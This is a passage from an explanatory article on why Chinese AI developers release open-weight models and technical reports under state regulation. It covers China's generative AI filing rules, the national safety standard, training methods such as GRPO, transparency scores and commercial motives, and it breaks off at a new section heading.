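# Why AI developers under strict state control publish their work openly, and what this means for safety

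## Which developers are these, and what does the state control?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, come from a fairly small number of developers, most of them American or Chinese. Several of the strongest Chinese developers put their trained models online for anyone to download, along with papers explaining how they built them. China's government censors political speech and requires companies to test their chatbots and file them with the state. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that it could also stop companies from releasing models, "whether through legal or other means". American developers face no such censorship, yet they guard their technology more closely. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, they generally keep their most capable models on private servers,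 where customers can use them but not download them.

China's rules for AI are strict, but most of them are not about releasing technology. This partly explains why Chinese developers publish their work openly despite state control.

### The developers

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. The best known is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which funded it. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, works through problems step by step. R1 alarmed investors so much that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the e-commerce group Alibaba, makes the Qwen models, which come in many sizes, the smallest light enough for a phone. Moonshot AI, a start-up with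 money from Alibaba and the internet company Tencent, makes the Kimi models. In November 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026), an article from the ruling party's newspaper, describes as the largest open model in the world. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, is a fast-growing start-up like Moonshot and Z.ai.

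ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is by contrast strongest in a service. Its chatbot Doubao had over 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). The difference is only one of degree, because Meinhardt and colleagues also list ByteDance among the large companies that pursue open models. Baidu, the search company, at first kept its models closed, and its chief executive was among China's loudest advocates of that strategy. The company then reversed course and released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. Chinese developers have evidently been able to choose either approach.

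### What "open" covers

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model can predict and then produce text. A developer that releases a model with **open weights** puts that file online, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter the model. Outsiders can use a **closed model** only through its developer's website, app or API, a paid connection that lets other software send requests to the developer's servers.

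Publishing methods is separate from releasing weights. A rival can learn a good deal from a technical report, which is a developer's own paper on a model's design, training and test results, even if the developer releases no weights. A company can also release weights without explaining how it produced them.

**Open source**, in the strict sense, requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for an outsider to rebuild the model. Meinhardt and colleagues call this level of openness uncommon. They profile four Chinese model families from 2025 (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5) and record that each has open weights, architecture and code, plus a public technical report. They do not list training data among the released materials.

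Official Chinese usage is looser. People's Daily Online says that "open source" in AI primarily means open weights, but then uses the broader term throughout. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", a phrase that Webster traces to a 2017 state plan, written before large language models existed. The loose usage matters in practice. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay warned in Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about a model whose origins they cannot fully examine, and weights alone do not let them examine much.

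### Ownership and informal pressure

The state can influence a company by owning part of it. Z.ai is the clearest case among these developers, with state entities investing alongside Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek, an offshoot of a hedge fund, is close to the opposite case. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it succeeded with limited direct state support, if any. Yet the two companies released their main 2025 models in much the same way. Each published a technical report within two weeks of launch and chose the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. If state shareholders were deciding what a developer may publish, the two companies' releases would probably differ, unless Z.ai's state shareholders wanted the same kind of release that DeepSeek chose. Two companies are a small sample, and a shareholder may use its influence on other matters, but ownership seems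 a poor explanation of who publishes.

Informal instruction is harder to document because it leaves few public traces, but DeepSeek's treatment gives some idea of how the relationship works. After its V3 model attracted wide attention, Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, invited the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a high-level symposium. Some of its executives have also reportedly faced travel limits. Chinese technology companies also saw what can happen when they displease officials during the crackdown on internet platforms that began in late 2020.

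Officials and developers also draft technical rules together. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax among its drafting organisations, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. A company that helps write such a standard presumably learns what regulators want well before it receives an order.

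### The 2023 interim measures, step by step

The main written rule is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven government bodies, including the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), issued it that July, and it took effect on 15 August.

The measures cover services, so they apply to any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, whether through a chat window or an API. Moving abroad does little to help a provider avoid them, because the regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures" against foreign services that fail to comply.

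Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values". They may not generate content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene or false. Providers are legally responsible, as producers of online content, for what their systems generate. When they discover illegal output, they must stop it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. Inspectors can require them to explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can lose the right to offer the service.

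Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover any general chatbot, also need a security assessment and a filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe this as a dual filing, in which the company files its algorithm with the central regulator and its generative AI service with the regulator's provincial office.

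The national standard that DeepSeek and the others helped to draft, in force since November 2025, supports this filing work and sorts the risks into 31 types. A company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31, with at least 50 questions for each of the 17 types that concern socialist values or discrimination, and updates the bank every month. Human checkers review the answers to at least 1,000 of the questions, and automated tools check a sample at least as large. In each sample, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

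In a separate test of refusals, the model must decline at least 95 percent of the questions on a list of forbidden ones and no more than 5 percent of those on a list of permitted ones. The permitted list must include questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a developer cannot pass by training its model to avoid the subject of China. In a note to the English version of the Standardization Administration of China's text, its translators call it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies replace their models.

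The filing system has grown large. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) listed DeepSeek among the services on the register at the end of March 2025. By 31 October 2026 the register held 1,245 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on new filings. Another 955 applications had registered with a local office, a lighter procedure open to products that only call on a model already filed. Once online, a product must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

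The state can also control AI services through app stores. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The store's operator said the apps lacked the licences they needed to operate in China, as quoted in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), an analysis of the filing rules from the Chinese law firm Han Kun.

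The measures also exempt companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI but have not offered it as a service to the mainland public. For open releases, this may be the most important paragraph in the measures. The April 2023 draft had no such clear exemption. Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), which compares the draft with the final text, shows that the original scope clause named research and development along with use. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, credit public comments for the change and expect it to lighten the burden on model development considerably. The change also reassured businesses that wanted to use the technology only among their own staff.

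### Serving the public and posting a file

Suppose a developer opens a new chatbot to the Chinese public, uploads the same model's weights to Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models, and posts a technical report. The chatbot needs an assessment and a filing, and the developer is responsible for what it generates. The measures mention neither the weights nor the report, which generate nothing on their own. A company in Chengdu that downloads the weights and builds its own public chatbot on them becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, but the measures do not apply to a company in Chicago that does the same for American customers.

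This is an interpretation, and a regulator could read the text differently. The definition of a provider covers those who offer services through APIs "and other means", and an official could argue that this includes offering a model for download to Chinese users. The exemption also applies only to work that is not offered to the public in mainland China, so DeepSeek could not invoke it for its chatbot.

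The content rules do affect the weights indirectly. The national standard's 90 percent threshold applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a company has to train the model to meet it and cannot rely on a filter. If the company then releases that same model, the weights retain the effects of this training. Webster observes that Chinese models carry some political discipline in their weights at release, and researchers have since measured how much. A foreign user who downloads a Chinese model therefore gets part of the censorship, but not the service-side safeguards, meaning the filters and monitoring on the developer's own servers.

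### Later rules

Nothing since 2023 has clearly changed the distinction between serving the public and publishing the technology. China still has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a separate rule for each technology or use as it becomes a concern. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces these rules from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to deep synthesis (synthetic text, voices, images and video) in 2023 and humanlike companion services in 2026. The deep synthesis rule is slightly broader than the others because it also binds "technical supporters", who supply the technology behind another company's service. A developer whose model powers someone else's app might count as one, but only if the app serves users in China.

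In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao counts three new developments in July 2026 alone, on AI ethics, agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and AI companions. Ethics rules deserve attention because, unlike rules for services, they can in principle apply to work that never leaves the laboratory. Filing is still based on the interim measures, which were more than three years old when the Cyberspace Administration of China cited them in its notice of 20 November 2026. The notice reports 133 new services in two months, including three that run on the user's phone and one AI companion.

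Guidance has moved further than binding law. In September 2026 TC260, the committee responsible for the national standard, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which includes safety guidelines for the research and development of models as well as their use. The framework's stated first priority is promoting innovation. In a broadcast interview carried by a Chinese-language news site, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter noted that the framework names prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models. In reply to another question, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that the framework is not compulsory, but that regulators can measure companies against it. A binding rule on open weights could plausibly start from the framework's wording on open-source models, but as of early December 2026 the framework was still advisory.

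### Political speech and technical knowledge

The national standard's 31 risks give a fair picture of what the filing system is for. They include subversion, separatism, defamation, invasion of privacy, leaking other people's trade secrets, and discrimination by ethnicity, sex or age. Apart from a catch-all for anything else the law prohibits, no item would stop a developer from explaining how its own model works. Article 6 of the interim measures encourages international exchange and the sharing of algorithm resources.

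The Chinese state controls political speech at the point where it reaches a Chinese audience, and its controls there are strong with or without AI. Webster notes that anyone who wants to address large numbers of people on Chinese platforms must pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance. To control technical knowledge, the state would have to act when a paper, a file or an engineer leaves the company, using other instruments such as export rules and travel limits. A government can therefore strictly limit what a chatbot tells citizens about their leaders without objecting to a paper on how to train one cheaply.

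## What do they publish, and what do they hold back?

China's filing rules place few limits on technical publishing, and the leading Chinese developers publish a lot. Most have released the weights of strong models, and several explain their designs and training methods in enough detail for a competent rival to copy them. They release very little of their training data. In 2026 several companies also kept their strongest models closed, some for a few weeks after launch and others with no promise to open them.

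### The main releases since 2024

DeepSeek first drew worldwide attention in December 2024 with V3, a general-purpose model, according to Fortune (2026). R1 followed on 20 January 2025. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few for each token (a word or part of one). According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper to run.

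The open models have since grown much larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). Both are too large for a home computer, but a company with enough servers can run them.

The table covers the main releases, plus two recent flagship models whose weights were not available in early December 2026. "Described" means the developer gives amounts or broad categories of training data but does not release the data. A dash means no confirmed information.

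| Model | Launch | Licence | Weights | Architecture | Training method | Code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | Custom, then MIT from March 2025 | Yes | Detailed | Detailed | For running the model | Described |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | MIT | Yes | Detailed | Detailed | For running the model | Described, with samples |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Technical report | Yes | Described |
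| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Modified MIT | Yes | Yes | Technical report | Yes | Described |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | MIT | Yes | Detailed | Detailed | For running the model | Described |
| GLM-5.2 | Mid-2026 | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | – | Yes, after ten days | Yes | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Aug 2026 | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Oct 2026 | – | Yes, after about two weeks | Yes | Launch post | – | – |
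| Qwen4-Max | Nov 2026 | None | No | Outline | Outline | – | – |
| MiniMax M4 | Dec 2026 | None yet | Promised | Outline | Outline | – | – |

A developer that releases a model's weights has little choice but to disclose the architecture too, because nobody can run the model without knowing how the weights fit together. Moonshot, for example, posted Kimi K3's weights and configuration on 26 July. A survey of model designs, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), was already in circulation, and its later revision records that K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token.

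Licences for open models vary in how much they allow. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which is about as permissive as the MIT licence. Moonshot's modified MIT licence for Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. DeepSeek kept the plain MIT licence for V4.1 Flash in October 2026. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, found this notable because other developers' licences seem to be becoming more restrictive.

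Some companies now sell access to a model before they post its weights. DeepSeek published R1's weights at launch. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were on Hugging Face. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check its benchmark results before the weights were released. Maier also noted that the announcement was a launch post that mostly listed benchmark gains, not a technical report. DeepSeek had explained much more about how it trained R1.

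### Group relative policy optimization

The best-known training method from these companies is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a small model for mathematics, introduced the method almost a year before R1 appeared.

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards the attempts, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Each reward is compared with a baseline, the reward the model was expected to get, because a right answer teaches the model less on a question it nearly always gets right than on one it usually gets wrong. The standard earlier method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict this baseline. GRPO saves a lot of memory and computing by dropping that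 network. Instead, the model answers the same question several times, and the average reward serves as the baseline.

If the model writes G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the **advantage** of answer i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers a maths question four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25, so the right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread, which is about 0.43 here, gives the right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong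 answers less likely. To keep the model from changing too fast, the algorithm caps the gain from shifting any token's probability in one update and penalises the model for drifting far from a reference copy.

If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need questions that the model gets right only some of the time. A rare success has a large advantage. In DeepSeekMath, the model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a single right answer among 64 has an advantage of about +7.9. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard, and proposed leaving that step out. This criticism was possible only because DeepSeek had published the formula.

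Shao and colleagues also reported their settings and results. They trained on about 144,000 questions, and the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. But the paper leaves some details open, such as which of two slightly different ways to calculate the standard deviation. The example above uses one, and the other would give +1.5 and −0.5. The difference hardly matters in practice, but gaps like this are why engineers who want to repeat a result exactly ask for the code as well as the paper.

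DeepSeek then applied GRPO to V3. It made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by skipping the usual first step of showing the model worked examples and only rewarding correct final answers in a set format. The model's score on a difficult American maths competition rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent, and it learned to write much longer chains of reasoning. DeepSeek added some worked examples when training R1, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

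The method is still in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, using GRPO for the reinforcement learning. A single model then learns to imitate all of the specialists on text it writes itself. MiniMax describes a similar plan for M4, with specialists in 28 areas and its own reinforcement learning algorithm, CISPO, instead of GRPO.

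### Latent attention and other engineering

DeepSeek's other widely known method, multi-head latent attention, makes models cheaper to run. As a language model writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token and uses them to work out which earlier words matter for the next one. This KV cache grows with the length of the text and can limit how many users a machine serves at once. Ordinary attention stores separate keys and values for many parallel units, called heads. Latent attention instead stores one short compressed list for each token in each layer, and every head recovers its keys and values from that list.

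*DeepSeek-V2* (2024), which introduced latent attention, reported a KV cache 93.3 percent smaller than that of DeepSeek's earlier 67-billion-parameter model and a maximum generation speed 5.76 times as high. Readers can check the first figure against the published specifications. The older model stores 194,560 numbers per token and V2 stores 34,560, a saving of 82 percent. DeepSeek also stored each number in about 6 bits instead of the usual 16, which brings the total saving to 93.3 percent. Latent attention therefore explains most of the reduction, but a reader who saw only the headline figure would attribute the whole reduction to it.

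V4 goes further by merging the stored entries of neighbouring tokens, in groups of 4 in some layers and 128 in others. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs about a tenth of the KV cache and 27 percent of the computation per token that the earlier V3.2 model needed.

The V4 report is also unusually frank about problems. Training very large mixture-of-experts models can become unstable, with sudden jumps in the error rate, and this happened with V4. Returning to an earlier saved copy helped only for a while. DeepSeek describes two fixes that worked. One uses a slightly older copy of the network to choose the experts for each batch of text, which adds about 20 percent to the training time while it is switched on. The company says that it does not fully understand why the fixes work, and that it is sharing them so that others can investigate. Rivals would otherwise have to learn about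 such fixes through expensive failures.

### R1 under peer review

Most technical reports appear without outside review, but eight reviewers examined *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) before Nature published it on 17 September 2025. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review at a journal.

The reviewers asked for more technical detail, including the kinds of data DeepSeek had used, and for less language that made the model sound human. The published version includes samples of the training questions and far more explanation than the January report. It also responds to a suspicion that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages containing text written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders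 cannot test that answer properly, because DeepSeek has not released the web pages.

The paper also gave the first figure for R1's training cost, $294,000. This covers 147,000 hours of Nvidia H800 use at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It excludes the cost of V3, the model DeepSeek started from, whose final training run cost about $5.6 million at the same assumed rent. Neither figure includes salaries, earlier experiments or the purchase of chips. The $294,000 is useful for estimating the cost of adding reasoning to a strong existing model, but is little help in estimating the cost of building a company that can do so.

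### Code, and DeepSeek's December releases

DeepSeek made two notable releases in the first days of December 2026, neither of them a new model. On 2 December it published the code it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. This code extends DeepInfer, the company's software for serving models to customers, first released in October. Brand and Lambert considered the October release one of the bigger open-source events of recent months. They wrote that leading companies were known to have much more efficient serving software than the public tools, but that none had shared it before.

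崔 (2026), in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？*, reported that the Ascend version had already handled large-scale user traffic for V4.1 Flash. By DeepSeek's own measurements, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds for requests averaging 98,400 tokens. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID research institute whom 崔 interviewed, said that the release includes the core code but not everything a full online service needs. DeepSeek has not yet published all of the parts that share cached results between machines and balance the load among them, so an outside team would have to build the missing parts itself.

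On 3 December DeepSeek also published a 12-page risk management policy, its first to describe when it would keep a model's weights private. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will now approve a model's weights separately from its online service, so a model could appear on DeepSeek's website and never become available to download. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three levels of control, which depend on how a model compares with others in particular areas of risk, such as cyberattacks. DeepSeek can release a model that is weaker than the best open model. One that equals or exceeds the best open model needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. At the highest level, DeepSeek cannot release the weights without documented evidence that the model is safely below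 its limits. The company says it remains committed to open weights.

### The missing data

In the V4 report, DeepSeek gives more detail about the model's design and training settings than about its training data. For V4-Pro, it gives the number of layers (61), the number of experts in each (384, plus one that is always in use), the learning rate and the size of each training batch. It explains how it built the training data in two paragraphs. There, DeepSeek says that the data amounts to more than 32 trillion tokens and includes mathematics, code, web pages and long documents such as scientific papers, and that the company filtered out automatically generated web text. It does not list the websites or books, or say how much of each kind of material it used.

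Withholding the training data makes a model harder to check as well as harder to rebuild. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the data included benchmark answers, copyrighted books or private information, or how much of the text came from a rival's model. They can tell whether a model's political answers come from its initial training text or from later training only by experimenting on the weights.

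Developers almost everywhere usually withhold their data, but some release it. Brand and Lambert report that the American chip maker Nvidia publishes most of the data for its Nemotron models. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, released some of the practice environments it used for reinforcement learning with its MiMo-V2.6 model, a release that Brand and Lambert call rare at that scale. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* lists SuperGPQA, a dataset for testing reasoning, among ByteDance's open releases. The test set is useful to other researchers, but it doesn't show how ByteDance trains its models.

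### Transparency scores

Open weights do not necessarily make a company transparent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover data, computing power, labour, the model itself, its risks, how people use it and the developer's policies. Weights count for only a small part of the total.

DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26. Among the American companies, IBM scored highest with 95, followed by Anthropic with 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before, although the group of companies also changed.

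On this measure, the two Chinese developers were somewhat less transparent than most of their large American competitors, even though they published weights and detailed technical reports. A closed developer can earn points on the index by explaining its usage policies, its data practices and how it monitors its products. DeepSeek mostly publishes what an engineer needs to run or imitate a model. The scores date from December 2025, before V4 and Kimi K3, and cover only two Chinese companies, so they are better evidence about kinds of openness than about China as a whole.

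### Downloads and derived models

Hugging Face counts how often people download each model, which gives a rough measure of reach. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of models from American developers at 15.8 percent. Much of the rest went to models from individuals and community groups, many of whom adapt companies' models.

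The Chinese share seems to have grown since then. In *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Spring 2026*, the platform's staff put Chinese models at 41 percent of downloads over the past year. The two studies probably group models differently, so the share may have risen by less than the difference between their figures, but China is ahead of the United States in both.

The Spring 2026 report also counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, more than from Google's and Meta's models combined. A derived model is one that somebody has trained further, compressed or otherwise altered. Qwen probably leads in large part because it comes in many sizes, and a student or a small company can afford to modify a small model but not one with 2.4 trillion parameters. Download counts are also a rough measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly and a company that downloads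 a model once may serve it to millions of people.

### Which companies keep their strongest models closed?

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* listed a series of recent models without open weights. Alibaba had launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services, and Z.ai was offering GLM-5-Turbo the same way. Tencent's main Hunyuan models and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 were also closed, as were two leading video generators, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0. ChinaTalk attributed the shift to the companies' need for revenue.

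Over the following months, the article's title proved not entirely accurate. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, and *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark for AI agents, lists their Hugging Face address alongside those of Kimi K3 and several Qwen3.5 models. MiniMax also released the weights of M3, which *K2-Horizon* (2026) counts among its open-weight competitors. In the summer, The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* named only Alibaba as having opened its flagship models and then pulled back from doing so. Baidu arguably did the same, since it opened the Ernie 4.5 models but kept ERNIE 5.0 closed.

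Alibaba has changed course more than once. It kept Qwen3.7 closed, then said on 19 July 2026 that its successor would be open, and released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max without open weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. However, a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), notes that Qwen3.8-Max was the first model in the Max line to have open weights. Among Alibaba's largest models, then, the open release of Qwen3.8-Max looks more like the exception than the closed launch of Qwen4-Max.

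Alibaba has been more open with the smaller Qwen4 models. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that Alibaba would release the small and medium sizes one after another, and by 4 December TechNode reported that the 35-billion-parameter version was open. Scientific American notes that OpenAI and Google also offer families of open models below their flagships. The Strategist reports that ByteDance also opens some models but keeps its main image and video generators private.

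It is not yet clear whether MiniMax will open M4. The company launched the model on 3 December 2026, and 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) reported a plan to open it within weeks. Two days later, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked M4 level with Kimi K3.1 Pro overall but still labelled it closed, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). Moonshot's recent record suggests that a delay of a few weeks doesn't necessarily mean a change of policy.

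DeepSeek and Moonshot have gone furthest in releasing their best work. When DeepSeek published V4's weights, it estimated that the model trailed the leading closed models by about three to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came even closer. Willison recorded a score of 55 on Artificial Analysis's index at launch, when the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. But Moonshot could have made a slightly stronger model than the one people can download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced the hacking material in its training data before it released the weights.

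## What do the companies gain by publishing?

When a company posts a model's weights, its competitors can sell the same model. In August 2026 Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash and at the same time put the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models and the companies that run them. 张 describes what followed in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, using a study by the research group Epoch AI. Other companies offered the model within hours, and Z.ai had 12 competitors after a day and 26 after 20 days, eight of them cheaper. In those 20 days Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 percent. Total use of the model grew by 17 percent, but Z.ai's volume fell by 70 percent.

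*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites an estimate that training a frontier open-weight model costs around $200 million. A company that spends that much and then lets others sell the model must expect to gain something else.

### Catching up with better-known rivals

A little-known company with the second-best closed model will struggle to win customers, because people who have to pay anyway can buy the best one. If they can download and alter the second-best model for free, they have a reason to try it. In *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, Chan (2026) credits openness with helping Chinese models catch up in adoption, even though they are generally not as good as the best American ones.

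In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said in an interview quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues that for a company with a leading model, open-sourcing it "would very likely be irrational". He said laggards might do it to stir things up. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, Yang described openness as partly a belief and partly a market strategy. He did not expect it to improve the base model, but thought it could bring in customers, such as a start-up that builds a legal assistant on K2.

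Openness may also help Chinese developers catch up as a group. Kevin Xu, in Interconnect's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, argues that they save effort by building on one another's releases, while closed American companies solve the same problems separately. This is plausible, but it does not explain why any single company contributes, since a developer can study DeepSeek's papers without publishing any of its own.

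Moonshot's revenue has grown quickly since it began releasing weights. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reported that it passed $100 million a year in early March 2026. By September it was about $1 billion a year. The models also improved a great deal over those months, so openness can explain only part of the growth.

### Customers who will not send data to China

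Anyone who uses a closed model sends data to the company that runs it. Many foreign organisations are unwilling to send their data to a Chinese company, and some are not allowed to. *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* notes that several American states have banned DeepSeek from official computer networks. With open weights, a customer can run the model on its own servers or rent it from an American cloud provider, so the developer never receives the data.

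Some American companies now use Chinese open models. Cursor, which makes programming software, used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 model, according to Fortune (2026), and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its simpler work. Fortune also reports figures from the payments firm Ramp, which tracks its customers' AI spending. Among businesses that buy AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models rose from 4.5 percent in January 2026 to 6.1 percent in July, though this includes businesses that use those platforms for American or European open models.

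The developer often earns nothing from these customers, who pay whoever runs the model. 张 reports Epoch's estimate that only about 8 percent of customers' spending on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. Some of the remaining 92 percent would never have gone to a Chinese company, so that figure overstates the sales DeepSeek has lost.

### Researchers who want to publish

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his fullest public explanation of why the company publishes in a July 2024 interview, six months before R1 made it famous. ChinaTalk translated the interview as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*. Asked whether rivals would copy the latent attention method that DeepSeek had just published, Liang replied that secrecy gives only temporary protection, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that had learned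 how to innovate, and that a rival would need time and money to build a similar one.

Liang said that open source and publishing papers "do not cost us anything". He said engineers enjoy seeing others follow their work, and the company earns respect, which helps it recruit. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". The team behind the V2 model consisted mostly of recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities, and nobody on it had returned from overseas. Liang said many of his staff cared more about research than money.

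Xu adds that Chinese laboratories have unusually close ties to universities, where open publication is the norm. Researchers at Moonshot may also prefer openness. A writer for The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, visited China in May 2026 and heard from Moonshot technicians that the company was divided. Its researchers liked open releases because of what they could build that way, while its marketers wanted to earn more by selling closed models.

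All of this evidence is testimony from employers and staff, and none of it compares how many researchers open and closed companies attract or keep. The recruiting motive also better explains why companies publish papers than why they release model weights. The researchers who invented GRPO would have received credit for the method even if DeepSeek had never released the weights of a model trained with it.

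DeepSeek also did not need revenue in 2024, because the hedge fund High-Flyer funded it. Liang told the interviewer that money had never been the problem, but that American bans on advanced chips were. Asked whether DeepSeek would eventually close its models, as OpenAI had, he said it would not, because "having a strong technical ecosystem first is more important".

### Cloud services around a free model

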